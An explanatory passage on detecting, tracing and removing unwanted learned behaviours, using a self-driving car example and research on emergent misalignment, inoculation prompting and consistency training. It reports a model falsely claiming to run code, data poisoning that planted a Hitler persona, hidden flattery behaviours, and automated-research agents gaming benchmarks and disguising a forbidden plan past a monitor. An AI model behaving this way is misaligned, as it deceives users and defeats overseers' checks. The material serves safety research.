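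The method also worked on a habit that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it can't, though the researchers' ordinary test prompts didn't reveal this. After training with 5% of the numbers, the model showed the habit at 64% of the level full fine-tuning produced. For two comparison behaviours, lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero.

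An auditor using this method doesn't need to know what triggers a behaviour but still has to guess what the behaviour is. The guess can be approximate, because the method also picked out seven of the *AuditBench* models when the training examples were only related to the hidden behaviour. However, the researchers had chosen those seven because they showed their behaviour clearly. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

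### Tracing a behaviour to its training examples

Once engineers have found a behaviour, they may want to know which examples taught it. The influence of one example on the honking car could be defined as:

influence = honk rate after training on everything − honk rate after training without that example

Directly measuring how much each of 2,000 scenes contributes to the suspect honk would mean training the car 2,000 more times. Faster methods estimate this from how each scene changes the model's internal numbers during training. A scene gets a high score if changing the numbers in the same direction makes the honk more likely.

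Measuring the influence of one training example at a time can miss the cause of a behaviour. In the earlier case of the car, 950 scenes combined summer clothes with a honk. Removing any one of them would hardly change the car's behaviour, because the other 949 teach the same rule. Every scene could therefore have an influence near zero, although together they caused the behaviour. Engineers have to look for groups of examples instead, and retrain without a whole group to confirm its effect.

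Sometimes the behaviour itself suggests where to search. Karvonen and colleagues describe a model that answered an English prompt in Russian. Its fine-tuning data included prompts that had been translated into English with their answers left in the original language. Another research team had found this explanation with a natural-language autoencoder, but Karvonen and colleagues report that Claude Opus could guess it from a description of the behaviour alone. OpenAI likewise found creature words in its fine-tuning data once it knew to look for goblins. In the subliminal learning experiments, reading the data would not have revealed the source of the student models' preference for owls, because their training examples contained only numbers.

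People without access to a model's training data can sometimes get the model to reproduce parts of it. Sheshadri and colleagues built some models that gave only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic. An agent investigating these models rarely discovered this by chatting with them. When a tool made the models write the user's side of the conversation, they invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With this clue, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

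### What turns up after release

Some behaviours are too rare for a test of any practical size to catch reliably. Suppose a habit appears in one of every 10,000 answers. A test with 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of missing it, but a service that gives a million answers a day will produce it about 100 times daily.

Users also put systems into situations that developers didn't think to test. Neighbours noticed the honking in Waymo's car park. A complaint can be useful even if it doesn't identify the problem, as when complaints about ChatGPT's overfamiliar tone led OpenAI to discover its habit of mentioning goblins.

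Developers can also search usage records instead of waiting for complaints. Karvonen and colleagues took tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had a model answer each one 30 times. An AI investigator read the answers, flagged unexpected behaviour and ran 5 to 15 experiments to find its cause, changing the prompt each time. A full investigation cost about one or two dollars.

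In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function whose inputs were named "max" and "min", although the function didn't use them as a maximum and a minimum. In 26 of 30 answers, the model misstated the range of numbers the function could return. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers, which showed that the names had misled the model. Nobody had planted this error or suspected the names in advance.

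Such a search works best when a single conversation looks odd. But one mention of a goblin can seem like a harmless joke, and people see the pattern only when they count the word across many answers and compare versions of the model.

Complaints also miss some behaviours. People rarely object to an answer that flatters them, and pedestrians may never find out that a car drove past them because of their looks. The company could compare its records of honks with ratings of everybody the car passed, but that would mean judging strangers' looks without their consent. It could instead treat a cluster of complaints as a lead and repeat the counterfactual test with volunteers.

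## Removing the behaviour, and checking that it is gone

Suppose the test with volunteers confirms that the car honks at people in summer clothes who are in no danger. Its engineers can change the recordings, the training objective, the trained network or the conditions under which the horn may sound. Changing the recordings or the objective means training the car again. Restricting when the horn may sound requires no training, but it leaves the learned rule in place.

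### Changing the data

In the example with two cues, only 100 of the 2,000 scenes are exceptions to the clothing rule, 50 in each of two groups. If the engineers keep only 50 scenes from each of the four groups, clothing matches the right answer half the time, while the hazard cue still matches it in 90% of scenes. Ordinary training then favours the hazard cue. This *rebalancing* discards 1,800 scenes. The engineers could instead keep all 2,000 and count each exception 19 times, so that the exceptions weigh as much as the other 1,900 scenes. But a large network can memorise the exceptions, which is how Sagawa and colleagues explain why equal weighting failed in their bigger models.

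Rebalancing also requires somebody to record what each pedestrian is wearing. At ten seconds per scene, labelling 2,000 scenes takes less than six hours, but labelling a million takes more than a year of full-time work. Dharmasiri and colleagues note that simple balancing competes well with other methods when these group labels exist, but that they are often missing, ambiguous or expensive.

They also tested whether a program could find the exceptions without labels. Scores based on how a network learns each example generally did better than a random ordering. Scores based on distances between embeddings were barely better than random on the more realistic datasets. On one set of car pictures, a distance-based score had an average precision of 5.2%, compared with 5.0% for a random ordering. Selecting the hardest examples sometimes produced a less skewed training set, but models trained on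 it didn't reliably do better on their worst-performing group.

Engineers can also add *counterfactual examples*. An editing program copies every scene, changes the pedestrian's clothing to the other kind, and keeps the original label. Clothing then matches the right answer in exactly half of the 4,000 scenes. However, most of the copies labelled "honk" show an edited overcoat, and most of those labelled "no honk" show an edited swimsuit. A network that can detect the editing could learn to honk at real swimsuits and edited overcoats, and it would be right in 95% of the scenes. On the road, where nothing is edited, it would honk at swimsuits as before. The engineers can prevent this by running both versions through the editing program, so that both carry its traces.

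The edited copies also repeat any mistakes in the labels. If a driver honked at a woman because of her looks, a copy edited to show her in an overcoat teaches the car to honk at her then too. The engineers then need *filtering*, which means deleting or relabelling the bad examples, and they need evidence of who was in danger other than the driver's honk.

Filtering works when each bad example is recognisable, as with the creature words that OpenAI removed. Owain Evans, who directs the research group Truthful AI, described a harder case in an interview with Qureshi (2026). His team trained a model on 90 biographical answers, such as a favourite composer, that together matched Adolf Hitler's life. Each answer was harmless, so a filter that checks one example at a time would pass all 90. After training, the model gave its name as Hitler and expressed his political views, although the researchers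 had kept politics out of the examples.

### Changing what training minimises

*Worst-group training* keeps the data but replaces the average in the training objective:

ordinary training: choose the rule with the smallest average risk

worst-group training: choose the rule with the smallest worst-group risk

With the car's 95% clothing cue and 90% hazard cue, the clothing rule has an average risk of 5% and a worst-group risk of 100%, while the hazard rule has 10% for both. Ordinary training therefore produces the clothing rule, while worst-group training produces the hazard rule.

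No other rule based on these two cues has a lower worst-group risk. Consider only people in summer clothes. Suppose the car honks in a share a of the scenes where the hazard cue points to "honk", and in a share b of those where it points to "no honk":

missed warnings = 1 − (0.9a + 0.1b)

needless honks = 0.1a + 0.9b

The two error rates add up to 1 − 0.8a + 0.8b. This sum is smallest, at 20%, when a is 1 and b is 0, so at least one of the error rates is always 10% or more. The drawback is that the average error on the original recordings doubles.

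The standard method, GroupDRO, gives each group a weight and raises the weights of the groups with the highest loss during training. It needs a group label for every training example. It can also stop working if the network memorises all 2,000 scenes, because the training error is then zero in every group.

A cheaper method called JTT ("just train twice") first trains an ordinary model, then trains a second one with the first model's mistakes counted k times. If the first model follows clothing, its mistakes are exactly the 100 exceptions. The weighted error counts for the second model are:

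clothing rule: 100k

hazard rule: 190 + 10k

The hazard rule has the lower count once k exceeds 190/90, or about 2.1, so counting each mistake three times is enough. But if the first model memorises the exceptions, it makes no mistakes and the second training run changes nothing. The method also gives extra weight to examples with wrong labels, which is a problem.

Engineers can also retrain only the last layer, which combines the network's internal features into an answer. A method called deep feature reweighting (DFR) freezes everything else and retrains this layer on a small set of examples with balanced groups. The car might need only 200 scenes. This works if the network already estimates hazards well but doesn't use the estimate to control the horn. It can't help if the network never learned to estimate hazards.

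Korakakis and colleagues compared these methods on language tasks, using the basic BERT model. The sentence and question pairs below are the shifted tests on which the usual shortcuts fail. The tweets come from a collection labelled for abusive language:

| Method | Sentence pairs | Question pairs | Tweets, average | Tweets, minority groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.4% | 33.8% | 81.3% | 35.6% |
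| GroupDRO | 72.5% | 52.9% | 76.2% | 57.3% |
| JTT | 71.8% | 52.5% | 76.1% | 55.6% |
| DFR | 72.3% | 53.5% | 76.3% | 56.9% |
| InterpoLL | 75.6% | 56.9% | 78.8% | 61.2% |

On the tweets, GroupDRO, JTT and DFR each gain about 20 points in the minority groups and lose about 5 points in average performance. Korakakis and colleagues class all three as needing prior information about the groups. JTT trains without group labels, but developers usually choose k by checking accuracy on a small set that has them.

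InterpoLL, the researchers' own method, doesn't need this information. A small, weak model first sorts the training examples into those it gets right, which probably fit the shortcut, and those it gets wrong. Training then blends the internal representation of each typical example with that of an exception that has the same label:

blended representation = (1 − λ) × typical example + λ × exception

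The program draws λ at random between 0 and 0.5, so the typical example makes up at least half of the blend. This weakens the shortcut feature while leaving the label correct. The method scored highest of the four on every test in the table, but its 56.9% on the question pairs is still close to the 50% expected from guessing. With T5-3B, a much larger model, it raised accuracy on those pairs from 51.2% to 65.1%.

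A training objective can also penalise the unwanted action directly, as one did for unnecessary web searches, but only if the action can be detected during training.

### Erasing a concept from the network

Korakakis and colleagues cite evidence that most of these training methods mainly change the last layer, so the shortcut feature remains in the network's internal representation. *Concept erasure* tries to remove it from there. Engineers train a probe to find the direction in the activations along which the concept increases. If h is the list of activations and w is that direction, scaled to length 1, they compute:

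edited activations = h − (h · w) × w

The product h · w measures how strongly the concept is present, and the subtraction sets it to zero. A later layer then gets no information about the concept from the activations along w, but it may still recover the concept from another direction, or from a combination of features that a simple probe can't detect.

Deleting the car's "attractive" output has the same weakness. Suppose that this output matched the right answer in 95% of the recordings, and that make-up agrees with the output in 95% of scenes. If the two kinds of error are independent, make-up matches the right answer in:

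0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of scenes

That still beats the hazard cue's 90%, so a retrained horn would respond to make-up. If make-up agreed with the deleted output in only 90% of scenes, it would match the right answer in 86%, and the horn would respond to the hazard cue. Deletion therefore works when the remaining features are poor substitutes for the deleted one. The remaining features may be good substitutes for attractiveness, since Park and He could predict CelebA's attractiveness label well from the other attributes.

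The engineers could also erase make-up, age, clothing and posture, but each feature they erase leaves the car with less information for recognising danger. Posture helps to show whether somebody is about to step into the road, and a child is more likely than an adult to run into it.

### Limiting when the horn can sound

Engineers can leave the network alone and add a condition:

honk only if the learned rule says "honk" and a separate hazard estimate is above a threshold

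Suppose the car follows clothing, and the separate estimate is as reliable as the hazard cue. In the 2,000 scenes, the results are:

| | Clothing rule | Clothing rule with the limit | Hazard cue alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless honks (1,000 safe scenes) | 50 | 5 | 100 |
| Missed warnings (1,000 dangerous scenes) | 50 | 145 | 100 |
| Missed warnings to people in other clothes (50 scenes) | 50 | 50 | 5 |

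The limit removes nine tenths of the needless honks, which pedestrians had complained about. But the five that remain are all at people in summer clothes, and missed warnings nearly triple. The man in the overcoat still gets no warning, because the limit can only block honks. A lower threshold would block fewer genuine warnings but let through more needless honks, and he still wouldn't get a warning.

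To warn him, the engineers would have to trigger the horn based on the hazard estimate alone. The learned rule would then add nothing useful, and they might as well remove it. The hazard estimate also has to be free of the same shortcut, since a network trained on the same beach and city recordings might rate people in summer clothes as more likely to step into the road.

OpenAI's instruction telling Codex not to mention goblins works like such a limit, which may be enough for a harmless verbal habit.

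### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is harder to identify fully than a single known behaviour, because a language model trained on one narrow fault also shows others. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. The model also praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts evoked a coding context.

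The flawed code alone doesn't explain the effect. When Betley and colleagues trained models on the same answers but had the users ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching, the models behaved normally on the standard questions. Evans's leading explanation, which he told Qureshi is incomplete, is that training changes the character the model plays. On this account, the text a model has been trained on makes a generally malicious assistant more plausible than one that is ethical about everything except Python. This resembles simplicity bias, because the broad change fits the examples more easily than the narrow one.

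Training examples don't have to be harmful to cause emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced it by training a model to express unusual tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on popular tastes had no such effect.

### Naming the unwanted trait during training

Training a model on flawed code does not harm its wider behaviour if the training prompts ask for flawed code. *Inoculation prompting* builds on this finding. The developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training examples, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Tan and colleagues demonstrated this by training GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model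 answered in English but still often used capitals.

The proposed explanation is that the instruction already makes the model likely to respond in Spanish, so training changes its general behaviour less. In an experiment that supports this, an instruction that depended on an invented fact reduced a trait only after the model had learned the fact.

Tan and colleagues then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. Misaligned answers became much rarer with all three, and the models still learned the narrow tasks, including writing insecure code. That is useful for an experiment, but a developer who wants secure code would still have to fix the insecure coding.

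In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on an ordinary shortcut. They trained a model to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4, and all others had 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this link, so a model that relied on it would do badly. Adding a well-worded instruction that described the link restored most of the lost accuracy. Instructions that named the wrong feature, such as shoe size, did much worse.

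In another experiment, they trained a model entirely on programs that passed one visible test by cheating. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model wrote correct programs more often after training than before. It had apparently learned correct syntax from the examples without learning to cheat as much.

The developer has to know the unwanted trait in advance and find words that bring it out. Wichers and colleagues recommend trying several instructions on the untrained model and choosing the one that produces the most unwanted behaviour. On the restaurant reviews, the amount of unwanted behaviour an instruction produced had a correlation of 0.90 with how well it worked, but in two other settings the correlation was only 0.57. Small changes in wording also mattered. When the trait was agreeing with a user's wrong answer, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better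 than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

Some models refuse harmful instructions, which may explain why the prompts tested in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) often failed to bring out emergent misalignment. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, the method also made misbehaviour more likely when someone explicitly asked for it.

### Steering during training

A developer can supply the trait through the activations instead of words. *Preventative steering* adds a steering vector for the unwanted trait, such as malice, while the model trains on the flawed examples. Because the vector pushes the answers toward the trait, training changes the weights less in that direction. The developer removes the vector before anyone uses the model. The developer doesn't have to search for good wording, but does need access to the model's internals and a vector that captures the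 right trait.

According to Dubiński and colleagues, Kaczér and colleagues compared several ways to prevent emergent misalignment during training, including steering with an "evil" vector. The most effective was to mix in ordinary instruction data, chosen because a well-behaved model would be likely to write it and a misaligned one would not. This method is also simpler than steering, though it has a weakness of its own.

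### Repairs that work only in some contexts

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether common repairs remove emergent misalignment or only confine it to certain contexts. They asked repaired models the standard questions, then asked them again with a cue from the flawed training data, such as a mention of the sea, a request to format the answer as Python code or a statement that the answer was for a class.

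| Model and repair | Misaligned answers, standard questions | With a cue from training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes mixed with 80% safe recipes for other dishes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with 80% helpful chat | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 helpful chats | near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% |

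The model trained on recipes gave sensible advice, such as freelancing, when asked how to make money quickly. When the question was about the maritime industry, it could suggest stealing cargo from ships. Every fish recipe in its training data was poisonous and every other recipe was safe, so the rule "misbehave when the sea comes up" fitted the data perfectly. Safe fish recipes would have contradicted that rule, but the developers had added only safe recipes for other foods.

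The repairs had some effect. After further training on helpful chats, the misalignment rate was 0.41% even with the cue. The teaching requests left GPT-4o with a rate of only 0.3%, though GPT-4.1 did not do as well. But a developer who saw only the scores on the standard questions would have thought all four models were safe.

Inoculation prompts can become cues for the behaviour they are meant to prevent. The researchers repeated the experiment with Hitler's biography, adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training examples. Without inoculation, models mentioned Hitler in 31% of answers when asked their name. With inoculation, models from nine of ten training runs almost never mentioned him when there was no system prompt, but did so in nearly all answers when given the inoculation instruction again. Some of these models mentioned him even when told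 "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and the persona returned only when the models were given instructions very close to the one used in training.

These experiments are small and used ordinary fine-tuning on written examples. Researchers at Anthropic found that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers and reasons before giving them. Dubiński and colleagues tested these two conditions separately and found that each helped but neither removed the problem. With the inoculation instruction present, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time after training on another model's answers and 11.6% after training on its own. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 3.1% after training on answers with written-out reasoning, compared with 18.4% in an earlier experiment without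 reasoning.

### Training a model to agree with itself

*Consistency training* is meant to repair a model without anyone labelling its answers. It rewards the model when its outputs agree, for example when the same question appears with and without a misleading cue. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven such methods on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They first gave each model one of four faults, then measured whether consistency training reduced it.

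One fault was the restaurant-review shortcut. Five of the methods train a model on answers it has generated and then selected, revised or scored. The model relied less on the shortcut in about half of the 173 runs with these methods, as expected by chance. A sixth method trains the model to give the same answer with the cue as without it. This reduced reliance on the shortcut in 14 of 20 runs, which could still be chance.

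The five methods did affect the other faults. They reduced cheating on tasks in 63% of runs and emergent misalignment in 72%. They reduced *sycophancy*, here meaning agreement with a user's wrong answer to a maths problem, in only 25%, and it got worse more often than it improved. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy survives because it is already consistent. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement, while the ways of cheating varied widely.

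The same reasoning suggests that a stable shortcut might survive because the behaviour it produces is already consistent. A car that honks at summer clothes may do so in sun, rain and fog alike. However, agreement between answers may not be what reduced the other faults. When the researchers trained models on a single self-generated answer to each question, without comparing or selecting answers, cheating and emergent misalignment also fell in most runs, while sycophancy hardly changed.

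Consistency training also increased compliance with harmful requests, a side effect that a developer measuring only cheating would have missed. The average score on a test of such compliance rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs.

### Automated researchers

No single repair works for every fault, so one approach is to try many. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do this for ten faults, including sycophancy, deception and social bias. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour and shared the result with the others.

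The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks for each fault. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score of 1 a method had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

They combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers and takes the nth root. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 53%, but the geometric mean is zero. As with worst-group risk, success on some benchmarks can't offset a complete failure on another.

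For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers then selected still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and reduced the faults in nearly all of the longer simulated conversations used as a final check. In a separate comparison, improving results on only one benchmark did not produce a repair that carried over to others.

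For seven of the faults, the researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

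A monitoring program flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Other agents built training data that imitated a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the flagged methods became a reported result, though an agent that tried harder to avoid detection might have succeeded.

The main limitation is that the paper's claim covers only the *well-characterized* failures named in its title. The agents need a benchmark before they can improve anything. Nobody had a benchmark for goblins before users complained, and the honking car's engineers would first have to find the clothing rule and build a test for it. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks.

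### Checking the repaired system

The engineers should start with new counterfactual tests, using scenes they did not use to choose the repair. If they try 20 repairs that all do nothing, and each has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Chen and colleagues guarded against this by choosing methods with one set of tests and keeping the simulated conversations for the end.

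A perfect result on the new scenes still leaves some doubt. If a car makes the same decision for the swimsuit and the overcoat in all n pairs of scenes, the true rate of different decisions could plausibly be as high as 3/n. With 400 pairs, that is 0.75%, or seven or eight of every thousand people the car passes. The result also applies only to the model tested. In the Hitler experiment, one of the ten inoculated models kept the persona, although the ten differed only in their random seed.

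The next tests should cover the original training contexts. A repaired car might have stopped honking at summer clothes in the city but still honk at them on the beach road in July, so the engineers should repeat the swaps there. For a language model, testers need prompts that resemble the flawed examples in topic and format, and reworded and reversed versions of any inoculation prompt. They can write these only if somebody kept the old training data and instructions. Dubiński and colleagues doubt that a tester without that knowledge would guess the right cues.

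The engineers then need to test related features, because a horn that no longer depends on clothing may depend on make-up, age or sex. They should change these features one at a time and in combination, since the retrained network may have replaced one strong cue with several weak ones. They can use the separate set of rated photographs to check whether the horn is still linked to attractiveness.

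A horn that never sounds would pass all of these tests, so the engineers also have to measure ordinary performance, counting missed warnings and needless honks in each group. They should decide beforehand how much loss they will accept. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if the whole 95% confidence interval for the model's score on general knowledge, maths or following instructions lay below the original score. With few test questions, that interval is wide and the check can miss a real loss. The 50 dangerous scenes with people in other clothes would be far too few for the car horn, because a car that misses 5% of such warnings still has about an 8% chance of giving all 50.
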